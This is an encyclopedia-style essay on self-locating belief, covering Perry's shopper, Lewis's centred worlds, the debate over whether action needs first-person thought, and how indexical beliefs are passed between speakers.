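# Self-locating belief in rational agents and in coordination between agents

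## Beliefs about who, where and when one is

A self-locating belief is a belief about one's own position in the world: who one is, where one is, or what time it is. The truth of an impersonal belief depends only on what the world is like, not on who holds it or when. Anyone who believes that Atlanta is the capital of Georgia is right, but a person who believes "I am in Atlanta" is right only while in Atlanta. People usually express self-locating beliefs with indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Philosophers also call these beliefs *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". The topic developed in the philosophy of language and mind, and is now also studied in decision theory, where an agent may know the relevant facts about the world and still not know its own place in it.

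Most discussions start from an example in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979). Perry describes following a trail of spilt sugar around a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, but Perry could not catch up with the shopper. He then realised that he himself was the shopper, so he stopped and rearranged the torn sack in his cart.

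A change in John Perry's beliefs seems to explain why he stopped looking for the shopper with the torn sack, but it is hard to say what he came to believe. He had correctly believed from the start that this shopper was making a mess. He would express his new belief as "I am making a mess". If "I" is replaced with his name, the belief no longer explains why he stopped. Believing that John Perry is making a mess will lead him to look into his own cart only if he also believes "I am John Perry", which contains the indexical again. Perry points out that "de Gaulle is making a mess" would explain his stopping just as well if he also believed that he was de Gaulle.

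Descriptions don't solve the problem either. Even if he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he would still need to believe that he was that philosopher. The description might also fail to fit him. If he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different store, his belief about the bearded philosopher in Safeway would be false, but what he expressed with "I am making a mess" would be true.

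Perry argues that he could have a belief about a particular man who is in fact himself, even one that involves no name or description, without realizing that he is that man. Philosophers call a belief about a particular individual a belief *de re*. To show this, Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees a reflection of a reflection of himself, takes it for the other shopper, points, and says truly, "he is making a mess". His belief is about the man who is spilling the sugar, but it makes him push his cart faster. *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979), published the same year by the philosopher David Lewis, uses a similar case from David Kaplan. A man watches himself in reflecting glass and believes that the trousers of the man he is watching are on fire, but does not yet believe that his own are.

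A self-locating belief is a state of mind, and an indexical is only the usual way of expressing it, though Perry's title makes the problem sound like one about words. In the mirror case, Perry uses an indexical, "he", but lacks the belief that matters. A thinker could also have such a belief without using an indexical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) recounts a thought experiment by Ruth Millikan in which each creature has a special name for itself, which it uses in all its self-locating thoughts and nowhere else. One of them might think "JP is making a mess" and straighten its sack, though its language has no word whose reference changes with the speaker. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still maintains that essential indexicals exist, in the sense he had in mind in the 1970s.

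The word "location" can also mislead, because self-locating beliefs are not only about place. Perry's trouble in the supermarket was failing to realize that he was the shopper spilling sugar, not losing track of the aisle or the hour. Someone can be ignorant only of the time. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows the whole course of his life, including that he lies awake all through the night of 13 to 14 February 1978, but who does not know at 3:49 a.m. that it is 3:49. Lewis concluded that the one wondering about the time is, strictly, a momentary stage of the man. A position in this sense is therefore one agent at one time in one world.

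Others wrote about the problem before either man. Gottlob Frege held in 1918 that each person is given to himself in a "particular and primitive way", Hector-Neri Castañeda argued in the 1960s that nothing can replace the "he himself" in "he believes that he himself is a millionaire", and G. E. M. Anscombe wrote on the first person in 1975. To account for first-person thought, Frege proposed private thoughts that only their owner can grasp. Perry (1977), in *Frege on Demonstratives*, objected that this account would have to extend to "now". Each instant would then need its own primitive way of appearing, available only to people at that instant, which Perry found very hard to believe.

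### Three arguments for a separate kind of belief

The arguments all oppose what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Simple Picture. On this view, to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a proposition, and a proposition is true or false of a whole world. So if two agents in the same world believe the same proposition, they are either both right or both wrong.

Lewis's case against it concerns two gods. They know exactly which world they live in, so they know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Set out in steps, this argument from ignorance runs:

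1. Each god is ignorant of something, so an adequate account of belief must include a state that he is not in and whose absence is his ignorance.
2. He already believes every true impersonal proposition, and failing to believe the false ones is no ignorance.
3. So the state he lacks is something other than belief in an impersonal proposition.

An opponent may attack the second step by arguing, as some philosophers do, that two worlds can be alike in every quality and differ only in which individual has which role. Perhaps there is a twin world in which the gods have swapped mountains, and each god lacks only the knowledge of which of the two worlds he lives in. Lewis replies by supposing that a god knows this too. The god still doesn't know which of the two mountains in his world he lives on. He even knows the proposition that he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain". But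 he doesn't know that his sentence would express that proposition, because the same sentence would express a different one if the other god said it.

Arguments of this kind end up with characters as odd as the two gods because the subject must have no description that he takes to fit him alone. In Perry's milder case, Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads a full biography of himself and a detailed account of the building. (*On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) retells an earlier example from Castañeda, in which a soldier performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory through an injury.) If Lingens thinks of himself as the only bearded man in a plaid shirt reading a biography of Lingens, he can work out where he is from the ordinary fact that the bearded man in the plaid shirt is on floor six. Keeping him ignorant requires a possible double, a universe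 with two indistinguishable halves, or gods who see every part of their world equally well from everywhere, and intuitions about such creatures are weak evidence.

Defenders can answer that the fact about the plaid shirt helps Lingens only because he already believes that he himself is the man in it. Lewis makes the same point about perception. Lingens can use books to get home only because he also believes that he is the one having these experiences, which is itself a self-locating belief. This answer seems right, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry observes, it rests on the theory that the case was supposed to support, so it will not persuade someone who doubts the theory.

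Arguments from difference require only that people share knowledge of the relevant facts, which is common. In a version of Perry's 1977 example, a bear attacks John while he is hiking with David. Both believe that the bear is attacking John and not David, but John curls up into a ball and David runs for help. The argument goes that their actions differ because their beliefs differ. Since they agree on every relevant impersonal proposition, the difference must lie in another kind of belief: John believes that the bear is attacking *him*. No further impersonal fact about the attack could account for the difference, because both men can agree on any such fact. The argument also works for one person at two times. Perry's professor believes all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, sits still at noon, and gets up when he comes to believe that it starts now. The weak point is the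 premise that a difference in action has to come from a difference in belief, which some philosophers deny.

The argument from sameness reverses the hikers example. David Hume, alone in his study in 1775, thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*". A madman called Heimson, convinced that he is Hume, thinks the same words. Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. If they believed the same impersonal proposition, both would be right or both would be wrong, because they live in the same world. Yet they surely believe something in common. Lewis insists on this because Heimson's head might match Hume's in every respect that bears on belief, and we describe people's beliefs to describe what goes on in their heads and moves them to act. So what they share is not belief in an impersonal proposition. The same pattern occurs in more ordinary cases. Perry imagines lost campers taking a true-or-false exam. All those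 who mark "This is Gilmore Lake" as true, own the same guidebook and want to leave the wilderness will set off up the same sort of path, whichever lake each of them is looking at.

Difference and sameness matter more than ignorance because their cases are familiar and because they also apply to attitudes other than belief.

### Centred worlds

Lewis began from a common way of modelling belief, in which a proposition is a set of possible worlds, a possible world being one complete way for everything to be. To believe the proposition is to hold that the actual world is in the set. A centred world adds a mark to the world. It is a triple (w, t, i), where w is a possible world, t a time in it and i an individual who exists there at that time. The idea goes back to W. V. Quine, who used it for a cat running from a dog. The cat wants to be on a roof and fears the dog's jaws, and some worlds contain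 one such cat on a roof and another just like it in the jaws. Quine could not sort those worlds into wanted and feared until he had marked a point in each. (He did not keep the theory in the end.)

With worlds so marked, the two kinds of belief come apart neatly. Let S be the set of centred worlds at which a belief is true. The belief is impersonal if S never splits a world, that is, if for every world w and any two positions (t, i) and (t′, i′) in it,

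(w, t, i) is in S if and only if (w, t′, i′) is in S.

A belief is self-locating if S contains some positions in a world and leaves out others. In the example of the hikers, the bear attacks John in world w₁ and David in world w₂.

| Position | "The bear is attacking John" | "The bear is attacking me" |
|---|---|---|
| (w₁, t, John) | true | true |
| (w₁, t, David) | true | false |
| (w₂, t, John) | false | false |
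| (w₂, t, David) | false | true |

The impersonal belief in the middle column separates the two worlds but not the two positions within each world. The belief in the last column separates the positions within both worlds. For someone who is certain that w₁ is actual, two rows remain possible, and no further fact about w₁ will rule out either of them. "I am John" will rule one out, since it is true only in the first and third rows. For the same reason, "John Perry is making a mess" explains what Perry does in the supermarket only when combined with "I am John Perry".

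Lewis applied the same device to decisions. Suppose Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is in the Stanford library, where the way out is down, and the other is in the Widener library, about 3,000 miles away, where the way out is up. Each man may go up or down, which makes four kinds of world, and Lingens may be either man in each, which makes eight cases. If both men go down, the Stanford man gets out and the Widener man does not. Whether that world is good for Lingens depends on which man he is, so to decide, he needs values attached to positions within worlds rather than to whole worlds. Let p be his credence, his degree of belief between 0 and 1, that he is the man at Stanford. Going down gets him out exactly when he is that man, so it succeeds with probability p, and going up succeeds with probability 1 − p. He should go down if p is above one half. His credence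 p concerns which man he is, not what the world contains, since he is certain that it contains both men.

Lewis thought that decision theory would otherwise change "very little", with probabilities and utilities assigned to centred worlds instead of worlds. That seems correct for a single moment of choice, but the rules for revising credences over time have needed more changes than he expected.

### Lewis and Perry on the same shopper

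Both men rejected the Simple Picture, but they revised different parts of it. Lewis revised its account of the objects of belief. He held that the object of a belief is a property, or equivalently a set of centred worlds, and that to believe is to ascribe that property to oneself. When Perry realises by the counter that he is the one making a mess, he ascribes to himself the property of making a mess. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, calls this the property theory and credits it to Roderick Chisholm as well as Lewis. The theory also covers impersonal beliefs. To believe that some shopper has a torn sack is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where some shopper has one. For Lewis, then, all belief is self-locating, and impersonal belief is the special case in which one locates oneself only among worlds.

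Perry kept ordinary propositions about individuals as the things people believe, but changed the account of how people believe them by distinguishing the proposition from the believer's *belief state*. A belief state works like a rule that takes a believer and a time and yields a proposition. The state that goes with "I am making a mess" yields the proposition that Perry is making a mess when Perry is in it, and a proposition about another shopper when that shopper is in it. In the version with mirrors, Perry believes the proposition about himself before he realises that he is the one making the mess, because he is in the state that goes with "he is making a mess". When he realises it, he gains a new belief state but no new proposition. The new state explains why he stops, although whether his belief is true still depends on the proposition.

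Lewis and Perry disagree about what Hume and Heimson believe when each thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*". For Lewis, they believe the same thing, because both ascribe to themselves the property of having written it, which only Hume has. For Perry, they are in the same belief state but as a result believe different things, Hume something true and Heimson something false.

Perry's second layer is useful when people move about or talk to each other. As noon passes, the professor goes from "the meeting will begin" to "the meeting is beginning" to "the meeting has begun". He believes the same thing about noon throughout, but he should prepare in the first state, move in the second and apologize in the third. Rip Van Winkle wakes after twenty years in the belief states he fell asleep in, and because he hasn't adjusted them, he has many false beliefs. The second layer also helps if Heimson persuades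 his psychiatrist that Heimson is Hume. The doctor has no delusions about himself, but Perry can say that he and Heimson accept the same proposition. Lewis has to reconstruct this agreement. On his account, the doctor ascribes to himself the property of standing in a certain relation to someone who is Hume, and the belief counts as about Heimson because Heimson is the person to whom the doctor stands in that relation.

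Lewis granted that the scheme in Perry's 1977 paper worked as well as his own, but doubted that its added complexity was worthwhile. Perry considered and rejected propositions that are true or false only for a person at a time, which look much like Lewis's properties. He objected that another shopper can believe that "I am making a mess" is true for Perry at that moment and still have no reason to stop. The objection has less force against Lewis, because in his theory one ascribes a property to oneself rather than judging it true *for* somebody. But this puts some of the first-person element into the act of believing, where Perry wanted it, so the two accounts are probably more alike than their slogans suggest. The three arguments do not favour either account. Lewis's version is more convenient for weighing acts under uncertainty, because probabilities can attach directly to centred worlds.

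### Desires

Desire has the same structure as belief. The two gods might want exactly the world they live in and no other, while neither cares which of the two he is. If one of them began to wish that he were the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more without wanting any further fact about the world. Lewis gives a more everyday example about time. He looks forward to the end of graduate admissions, and when it comes he will be glad that the chore is over. His gladness will not be about living in a world where admissions take up certain dates, because he already knew that while he was still miserable.

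Desires of this kind matter most when there are several agents. Suppose that A wants to lead and B wants to follow. Both prefer the worlds in which A leads and B follows, so a list of the worlds each favours would show no difference between them. They still behave differently, because each wants a different property for himself. Now suppose that both want to lead. In the self-locating sense they want the same thing, but if there is room for only one leader, no world will satisfy them both.

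## Whether acting requires a first-person belief

Perry stopped chasing the messy shopper when he came to believe that he himself was making the mess. From cases like this, many philosophers have drawn the much more general conclusion that nobody can act without some thought they would express with "I". A rationalization explains an action by giving the beliefs and desires in light of which the agent acted. If these philosophers are right, every complete rationalization cites a first-person thought, and an impersonal rationalization, which cites none, always leaves out something indexical.

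Ruth Millikan's *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), and Ofra Magidor's *The Myth of the De Se* (2015) all deny that acting requires a first-person belief. Cappelen and Dever went furthest, setting out to show that "the entire topic is an illusion". Perry replied to them in a 2019 book, and de Ponte, who quotes that line, calls his reply devastating.

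The thesis covers every possible action, so a single possible action without a first-person thought would refute it. Sceptics don't have to show that people act this way, which is why their examples often involve gods and robots. For a defender, showing that Perry needed a first-person belief to stop pushing his cart isn't enough. The thesis is also independent of whether self-locating beliefs need a theory of their own. Magidor points out that someone could think first-person thoughts are especially important for action and still explain them with the same tools as any other thought.

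The sceptics also think that Perry's case is an ordinary example of how swapping one term for another with the same referent, here "John Perry" for "I", can spoil an explanation of action. Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, illustrates this with someone who wants to send a missile to Hesperus and knows how to send one to Phosphorus, but does nothing because he doesn't know that they are the same planet. Nobody infers from this that all action requires thinking of something as "Hesperus". Valente, in *What is special about indexical attitudes?*, replies that indexical attitudes would still be special because of what it takes to share someone else's.

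### François under the table

The debate's central example comes from Cappelen and Dever's book. François ducks under a table just before someone shoots at him. Here are two explanations of his action, slightly reworded.

| | First-person | Impersonal |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Someone is about to shoot me | Someone is about to shoot François |
| Desire | That nobody shoot me | That nobody shoot François |
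| Belief | If I duck under the table, the shot will miss me | If François ducks under the table, the shot will miss him |
| Action | I duck under the table | François ducks under the table |

Cappelen and Dever claim that the explanation on the right can be complete. The natural objection is that François might not know that he is François. If he thought that François was the man by the window, he could have both beliefs and the desire on the right yet stay in his chair, perhaps shouting a warning. The explanation seems to lack the belief "I am François".

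José Luis Bermúdez turned this complaint into an argument with three premises:

1. A rationalization does not correctly reconstruct an agent's reasoning if someone could have all the beliefs and desires in it and not perform the action.
2. An agent who has all the beliefs and desires in an impersonal rationalization will not act on them if she believes that she is not the person they refer to.
3. For any impersonal rationalization, an agent could have all the beliefs and desires in it and still believe that she is not that person.

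It follows that impersonal rationalizations are incomplete. In *Temporal indexicals are essential*, Morgan agrees that the argument is valid and that only a missing indexical could make these rationalizations incomplete. He rejects the argument because a sceptic can reasonably deny its second and third premises.

The first premise is too strong, because explanations of action hold only when other things are equal. Magidor notes that "hard-wired, physiological constraints" can lead two people with the same beliefs to do different things. In *Understanding 'I'*, a review of Bermúdez's book, Cappelen and Dever (2017) give the example of Alex, who is thirsty, believes there is water in the glass and picks the glass up. Her thirst and belief explain her action, even though someone else with the same thirst and belief might fail to act because they are paralysed or tied to a chair.

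Bermúdez could restrict his first premise to normal conditions, but his third premise would then also have to hold in normal conditions, so being mistaken about who one is would have to count as normal. Cappelen and Dever see no reason to grant this, and they parody his reasoning. Alex would not lift the glass if she believed that doing so would cause the torture of everyone on earth, so by similar reasoning, no explanation of her drinking is complete unless it cites a belief about torture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* makes the more general point that once Bermúdez sets aside everything that can defeat an action, his opponents will say that this includes mistaken beliefs about who one is.

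The parody does show that an explanation need not rule out every belief that would have stopped the action. But the belief about torture would give Alex a strong reason not to drink, whereas François's belief that he is someone else would make his beliefs about François irrelevant to what he himself should do, without giving him a reason to stay in his chair. So a defender can say that "I am François" is a step in the reasoning, while the absence of a belief about torture is a background condition.

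An example from Bermúdez supports this reply. Why would someone go to collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to her that she might have won? Cappelen and Dever answer that it has never occurred to Alex to wonder about torture either, and she still drinks. Their answer seems less convincing than the example, because the raffle winner lacks the thought that would connect the prize with her.

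Morgan objects that the second premise fits only rationalizations that mention the agent. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, Herman closes a door because he believes that Nora is in danger and that closing it will keep her safe. The premise implies that Herman would not act if he believed, correctly, that he was not Nora. In a similar case from Magidor, she intends that Oxfam receive a donation and reaches into her pocket for a banknote. A defender of the premise may insist that Herman must also want that *he* close the door. Morgan replies that people often achieve their ends by means they never think about. Someone who makes a fist twitches the muscles of her arm without wanting to twitch them, and perhaps Herman's desire that Nora be safe can move his arm in the same way.

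### Names that move their bearers

Morgan argues against the third premise using Millikan's idea that each thinker has a special name for itself. Millikan calls it an *active self-name*, because it is tied directly to the thinker's know-how for moving its own body, and she writes hers "@RM". When she says "I", she expresses a thought that contains this name. But the name isn't indexical, since its reference to Millikan doesn't depend on her being the one who uses it. If François's desire is that @François duck, he can hardly believe that he is not the person it is about, because he would then believe that he is not himself.

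Active self-names seem to remove the indexical word but not self-location. In the supermarket, Perry could believe that John Perry is making a mess without believing that @JP is making a mess, and he will stop only when he believes the second. The gap between "John Perry" and "I" has become a gap between "John Perry" and "@JP", and he still can't close it by learning more about the world.

Something does change, however. The belief that @JP is making a mess is true in exactly the worlds in which John Perry is making one, so no two positions in a world need differ over its truth. Someone who accepts Millikan's proposal can therefore do without Lewis's centred worlds as objects of belief. What remains special about the belief is what it does, since it is the one that moves Perry's hands. (Two shoppers who each think "I am making a mess" would have different beliefs on this view, and what they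 have in common would be only that each belief contains its holder's active name.)

Being able to control someone under a name isn't enough to make it a name for yourself. A phone app might have arrows that move a person called Judy around a town. You tap the arrows to send her one block north, too absorbed in the screen to notice that you are Judy. You have intentionally moved Judy, who is you, one block north, but you have not intentionally walked a block north. Millikan could answer that your active self-name is the one you use to move your thumb, and that "Judy" only names something your thumb controls. This seems a fair answer, but it means that an active self-name must be the name under which its bearer acts directly, and a name with that role looks very much like a first-person way of thinking.

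### Actions that only one agent can perform

Cappelen and Dever doubt that agents need to represent themselves at all. They still need to explain cases like that of the two hikers, who agreed about the bear but acted differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Anais shares François's desire and both of his beliefs in the right-hand column, yet François ducks and Anais runs for help. A defender of the view that acting requires a first-person belief would say that François also believes that he himself is François.

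In their book, Cappelen and Dever proposed instead that François and Anais differ in what they are able to do. Each agent has an "action inventory" of the actions he can perform. His third-person beliefs and desires produce third-person intentions, for example that François duck. He keeps comparing his intentions with his inventory and acts when he notices a match. An intention with no match has no effect. François and Anais may both intend that François duck, but *François ducks* is only in François's inventory, so only he can act on the intention. Magidor makes much the same point about running: "Jack lifts Jack's legs to run while Jill lifts Jill's legs to run". In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) explain that they meant the model as one possible way of acting on which impersonal explanations would be complete, not as a theory of how people act.

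Dilip Ninan objected that two people can also do the same thing. *François ducks* may be an action that only François can perform, but Anais can duck too. Since ducking is available to both of them, their stocks of available actions don't explain why only one of them ducks.

Cappelen and Dever reply that whether two people do the same thing depends on how we classify actions. Two people with the same beliefs and desires need not both do something dangerous, because the situation may be dangerous for only one of them. No similarity short of identity guarantees that two agents will act alike under every classification. Cappelen and Dever expect agents with the same beliefs, desires and available actions to perform actions with the same content, such as *François ducks*, and they think this regularity is enough for everyday explanation.

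They add in a footnote that they can get nearly the regularity Ninan wanted by comparing people's beliefs and desires with the agent left out. This concedes more than it seems to, because leaving the agent out of "someone is about to shoot François" requires checking whether the person who holds the belief is François. If he is, a blank replaces the name, but if the believer is Anais, the name stays. The comparison therefore sorts people by whether their beliefs are about themselves. It also fails in Perry's mirror case, where his belief about the man in the mirror is in fact about himself but doesn't make him change what he is doing.

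Stephan Torre raised a different problem, which is that an agent may not know that an action is available to it. Suppose Anais has the magical power to make François duck but doesn't know it. *François ducks* is now one of her available actions, and she has every reason to perform it, but she still runs for help. Torre concludes that François must believe that making François duck is one of *his own* available actions, which is a first-person belief.

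Cappelen and Dever accept that such cases are possible, but deny that agents act only on abilities they believe they have. An ultramarathon runner may be convinced that she can't finish, keep going because she wants to finish, and finish. So suppose that François doesn't believe that he can duck either. He and Anais no longer differ in their first-person beliefs about what they can do, but he ducks and she doesn't. Cappelen and Dever argue that the belief Torre asked for doesn't explain this difference, and suggest that habit does. Infants flail about, stumble on some of their abilities and become disposed to use them again. Two people may both be able to wiggle their ears, though only one is in the habit of trying. Anais isn't in the habit of working magic, so it never occurs to her to try.

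The runner is a good counterexample to the claim that one must believe one can do something in order to do it. But the revised case does not give the two people all the same first-person beliefs. In Torre's example, a man's trousers catch fire while a woman stands nearby. Whatever either of them believes about their abilities, the man would say "My pants are on fire" and the woman would say "Your pants are on fire". Cappelen and Dever complain that their opponents stipulate that there is no third-person difference and then allow themselves to discover a first-person one, but Torre's example includes a first-person difference from the start.

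### The god who acts by thinking

Some of Cappelen and Dever's other examples don't rely on a set of actions that the agent can perform. People who want a beer from the refrigerator have to get a hand to the door. But a god might control the world directly, so that it could put a beer on the table just by intending one to be there. Such a god doesn't need a belief about itself or its location.

A god with limited powers doesn't automatically need a first-person belief to act. Suppose Semiramis, a demigod, can put a beer on the table by intending it but can't put a biscuit on the sideboard. She doesn't have to know what she can do, because she could be an optimist who intends all sorts of things and sometimes succeeds. Or a trainer could have given her an electric shock for each intention about biscuits and ambrosia for each intention about beer, until she formed only intentions about beer.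 Her intentions would then stay within her powers without her having any belief about the limits of those powers.

Jeeve Stobs, an absent-minded chief executive, is a human version of the god. He never keeps track of where he is, because his assistants bring him whatever he asks for. If he becomes too distracted to ask, they monitor his brain and act on what he wants. One may object that the assistants need to know where things are. Cappelen and Dever reply that their argument needs only one agent who acts without first-person beliefs. They are right about the thesis as literally stated, but Stobs and the god can act without such beliefs for different reasons. The god's position makes no difference to what its intentions bring about. Stobs's assistants have to take his position into account, even if he doesn't, because it greatly affects how a beer can reach him.

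Cappelen and Dever agree that when an agent acts through a body in one place, its location affects how it must act, but they think it doesn't follow that the agent must represent its location. A baseball player who catches a fly ball runs so that the tangent of the ball's apparent angle of elevation changes at a constant rate. He doesn't need a belief about tangents, only a visual system and legs that respond in the right way. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people are like demigods with power over their own fingers and toes, able to twitch a finger without working out where it is. They think this control extends some way beyond the body, as when a driver rights a skidding car without a separate intention to turn the wheel.

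### Finding one's way

This is plausible for fingers and perhaps for cars, but less so for a journey across an unfamiliar town. A more moderate position than the original thesis is that some kinds of action require indexical thought, whether or not all do, and that finding one's way with a map or directions is one of them. Suppose that Ahab wants to get to High Street and has a map on which it lies one block north of Main Street. He is on Main Street and knows which way is north, but he doesn't know which street he is on. To use the map he has to think of some place in two ways, once by its name on the map and once as "here" or "the street I'm on". (He might simply wander until he saw the right sign, just as one can get out of a simple maze by keeping a hand on the wall, but then he would not be using the map to find his way.)

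A better map alone cannot show a reader where he is. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined adding the reader himself to the map, with a label for the place and time at which he is reading it. The reader still needs to know that he is the person with that label, and a further map showing this would raise the same problem.

On the available-actions proposal, seeing a street sign might cause Ahab to believe "Ahab is on Main Street". Given the map and his desire that Ahab get to High Street, he would then form the intention that Ahab go one block north, which he can do. But he may also have beliefs about another man called Ahab. For his legs to move at the right moment, his mind must treat beliefs about one particular Ahab as relevant to moving them. His way of representing that man then functions as an active self-name.

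In *The Essential Non-Indexical*, Salje argues that philosophers have focused so much on indexicals that they have neglected how much agents also depend on thinking of themselves in non-indexical ways. For example, Ahab needs the names on the map as much as he needs "here".

### Acting at the right time

Most writers on both sides have assumed that whatever holds for "I" holds for "now". Morgan thinks this is a mistake, and that action requires thoughts about the present even if it does not require thoughts about oneself. He rewrites Bermúdez's argument with "now is not the time referred to" in place of "she is not the person referred to". Someone who believes it is not yet time for her meeting will stay where she is, like Perry's professor.

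Neither of the objections to Bermúdez carries over easily to beliefs about what time it is. An active name works because it can occur repeatedly with the same effect on the same body. If one repeatable inner name stood behind every use of "now", it would have to refer to 3 p.m. at 3 p.m. and to 8 p.m. at 8 p.m., which would make it an indexical. If each moment had a new name, no name could occur twice, so nobody could have a settled disposition to act on it. Leaving out the time, as one can leave out the agent, doesn't help either, because a desire to go to a meeting at some time doesn't explain why anyone sets off at 3 p.m.

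Morgan later gave a deeper reason for the contrast. We can ask of any action why this agent performed it rather than someone else, and why it happened when it did. When Magidor donates to Oxfam, her intention that Oxfam receive some money doesn't mention her, but it is *her* intention, and a person's intentions can result only in her own actions. This is enough to explain why she was the one who reached into her pocket. Morgan says that even if I used your unconscious body to carry out my plan to shoot a president, the shooting would be my action, since you would have done nothing intentionally.

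Beliefs about the present time are different, because an intention can last. If Morgan does his physiotherapy exercises at 12.03, an intention at that moment to do them at some point doesn't explain the timing, since he could have had the same intention an hour earlier and acted on it an hour later. An intention to do them at 12.03 doesn't explain it either, unless he also knew that it was 12.03. An agent has to choose when to act, but never which agent to act through. Morgan's conclusion seems right for anyone who makes plans and carries them out later, but a creature that acted on every intention as soon as it formed might not need to think of any time as "now".

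### What an intention is about

Matthew Babb and others have defended the original thesis by appealing to how intention works. In practical reasoning, a person works out what they themselves will do, and the resulting intention is satisfied only if they do it. On this view, François's third-person beliefs and desires about François cannot by themselves lead him to form an intention, because they don't bear on the question "What am I to do?" To say that someone intends that a pair of shoelaces be tied would strictly mean that he intends to see to it that they are tied.

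Morgan has a counterexample to this last claim. Suppose I intend that the birds in the garden have enough food, but hope they will find worms so that I won't have to do anything. If they do, my intention is satisfied, although I didn't see to anything. It is harder to find an adult who acts on such an intention without also having a first-person one, since people easily notice what they intend and realise that they will have to do something about it. But a thought that is present whenever someone acts need not explain what they do. As Morgan observes, each of us always believes "I am I", and that belief explains almost nothing we do.

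Many intentions are simply intentions to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the content of François's intention might be just *to duck*, rather than *that François duck* or *that I duck*. Anais could have the same intention, but each person's intention is satisfied only if that person ducks. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such an intention first-personal. Either way, it concerns whoever has it, and François can have it without first identifying himself as anyone.

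### Belief and wiring

Cappelen and Dever's robot, Robbie, illustrates what remains in dispute. Robbie uses cameras, microphones and GPS signals to build a map with its origin at the centre of the earth. The map includes Robbie as one more object, labelled "R". A program for putting a book on a table finds the book nearest to R, runs the motors until R reaches it, and lifts the book. Robbie also stores maps of how things should be, and acts to bring about whichever is close enough to the current map. Cappelen and Dever say that Robbie acts without any first-person belief and that there is "no sense in which he knows which object he is".

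The wiring in such a machine sends Robbie's commands to Robbie's own motors and keeps R at Robbie's location. The first function requires no belief, just as a person needs no belief to make her own finger twitch. But the program also calculates distances from R, and this works only as long as R marks the place where Robbie is. If a technician switched Robbie's GPS receiver with that of a second robot of the same make, Robbie would still move its own arms, but it would calculate distances from the other robot's position and close its gripper on empty air. To recover, it would have to use its cameras to work out which of the two robots on the map it was.

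A state that can be wrong in this way, and that evidence can correct, functions as a self-locating belief, even if it is only a label on a map. On one view, first-person beliefs add nothing to a person's picture of the world and only act like policies for revising it. When François hears a shot hit the wall behind him, he will conclude that François is in danger if he believes he is François, and will otherwise conclude nothing about François.

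So an agent can rely on built-in information about whatever stays the same for as long as it acts. For most people that includes which limbs are theirs, and for a robot bolted to the floor it could include where it is. The agent has to find out anything that changes or that it might get wrong, and keep that information up to date. An agent that moves around needs to keep track of where it is, and one that plans ahead needs to keep track of the time.

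## Passing self-locating information between agents and across time

An agent often relies on what others tell it, or on what it remembers, to know where it is or what time it is. Agents can pass on most information unchanged. If Anne tells Bob that lead has the atomic number 82, he can come to believe exactly what she believes, and he can go on believing it next week. This case fits the model of communication that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "package delivery", in which a speaker puts her belief into words and a hearer who trusts her ends up with the same belief. The philosopher Clas Weber divides the model into two principles: a sincere speaker expresses what she believes, and a trusting hearer comes to believe what she expressed.

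Suppose Andy tells Mike, "My trousers are on fire." If Mike copied the belief Andy expresses in those words, he would falsely believe that his own trousers were on fire, and would beat at them instead of helping Andy. Andy wants Mike to believe that the man talking to him is on fire, and to fetch some water. Sometimes a speaker wants to produce a self-locating belief that he doesn't have himself. Someone who tells the amnesiac Lingens "You are Rudolf Lingens" wants him to think "I am Rudolf Lingens", which would be false if the speaker thought it. "You're muted" and "It's your turn" work in the same way.

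A self-locating belief is true at some positions in a world and false at others, so copying it from one position to another can make a true belief false. Changing the language would not prevent this. The problem arises on Perry's account of belief as well as Lewis's, because a belief state that is right for Andy can be wrong for Mike.

### Repairing the model of communication

One repair, called *recentring*, lets the hearer translate what the speaker says. Andy expresses the belief "my trousers are on fire", and Mike comes to believe "the man addressing me has his trousers on fire". This keeps the first of Weber's principles and gives up the second. Weber, in *Being at the Centre*, argues that both belief and communication need contents built from centred worlds. The main objection to recentring is that it makes successful communication harder to define. Mike could also translate Andy's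 words as "the man by the window has his trousers on fire", and another hearer will translate them differently again. Defenders of recentring have to explain which of these beliefs count as understanding Andy, whereas the simple model required only that speaker and hearer believe the same thing.

*Decentring* keeps the simple model but has speakers communicate only impersonal content. Andy is certain that he is Andy, so he can infer either of "my trousers are on fire" and "Andy's trousers are on fire" from the other. He tells Mike the second. Mike is certain that he is talking to Andy, so he infers that the person he is talking to needs the water. Sarah Moss, who defends a version of this view, describes such pairs of beliefs as "equivalent given certainties".

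But a speaker may have no impersonal belief of the right kind. Lingens can shout "I'm lost" in the library without being certain of any name or description that fits only him. Robert Stalnaker, another defender of decentring, concedes that his approach needs *haecceities*, which are properties of being one particular individual, whatever that individual is like. Lingens's shout can then express the proposition that this very man is lost. Weber (2015), in *Indexical Beliefs and Communication*, objects that Stalnaker wanted impersonal contents because they allowed a simple account of communication, and that he can keep them only by abandoning that account.

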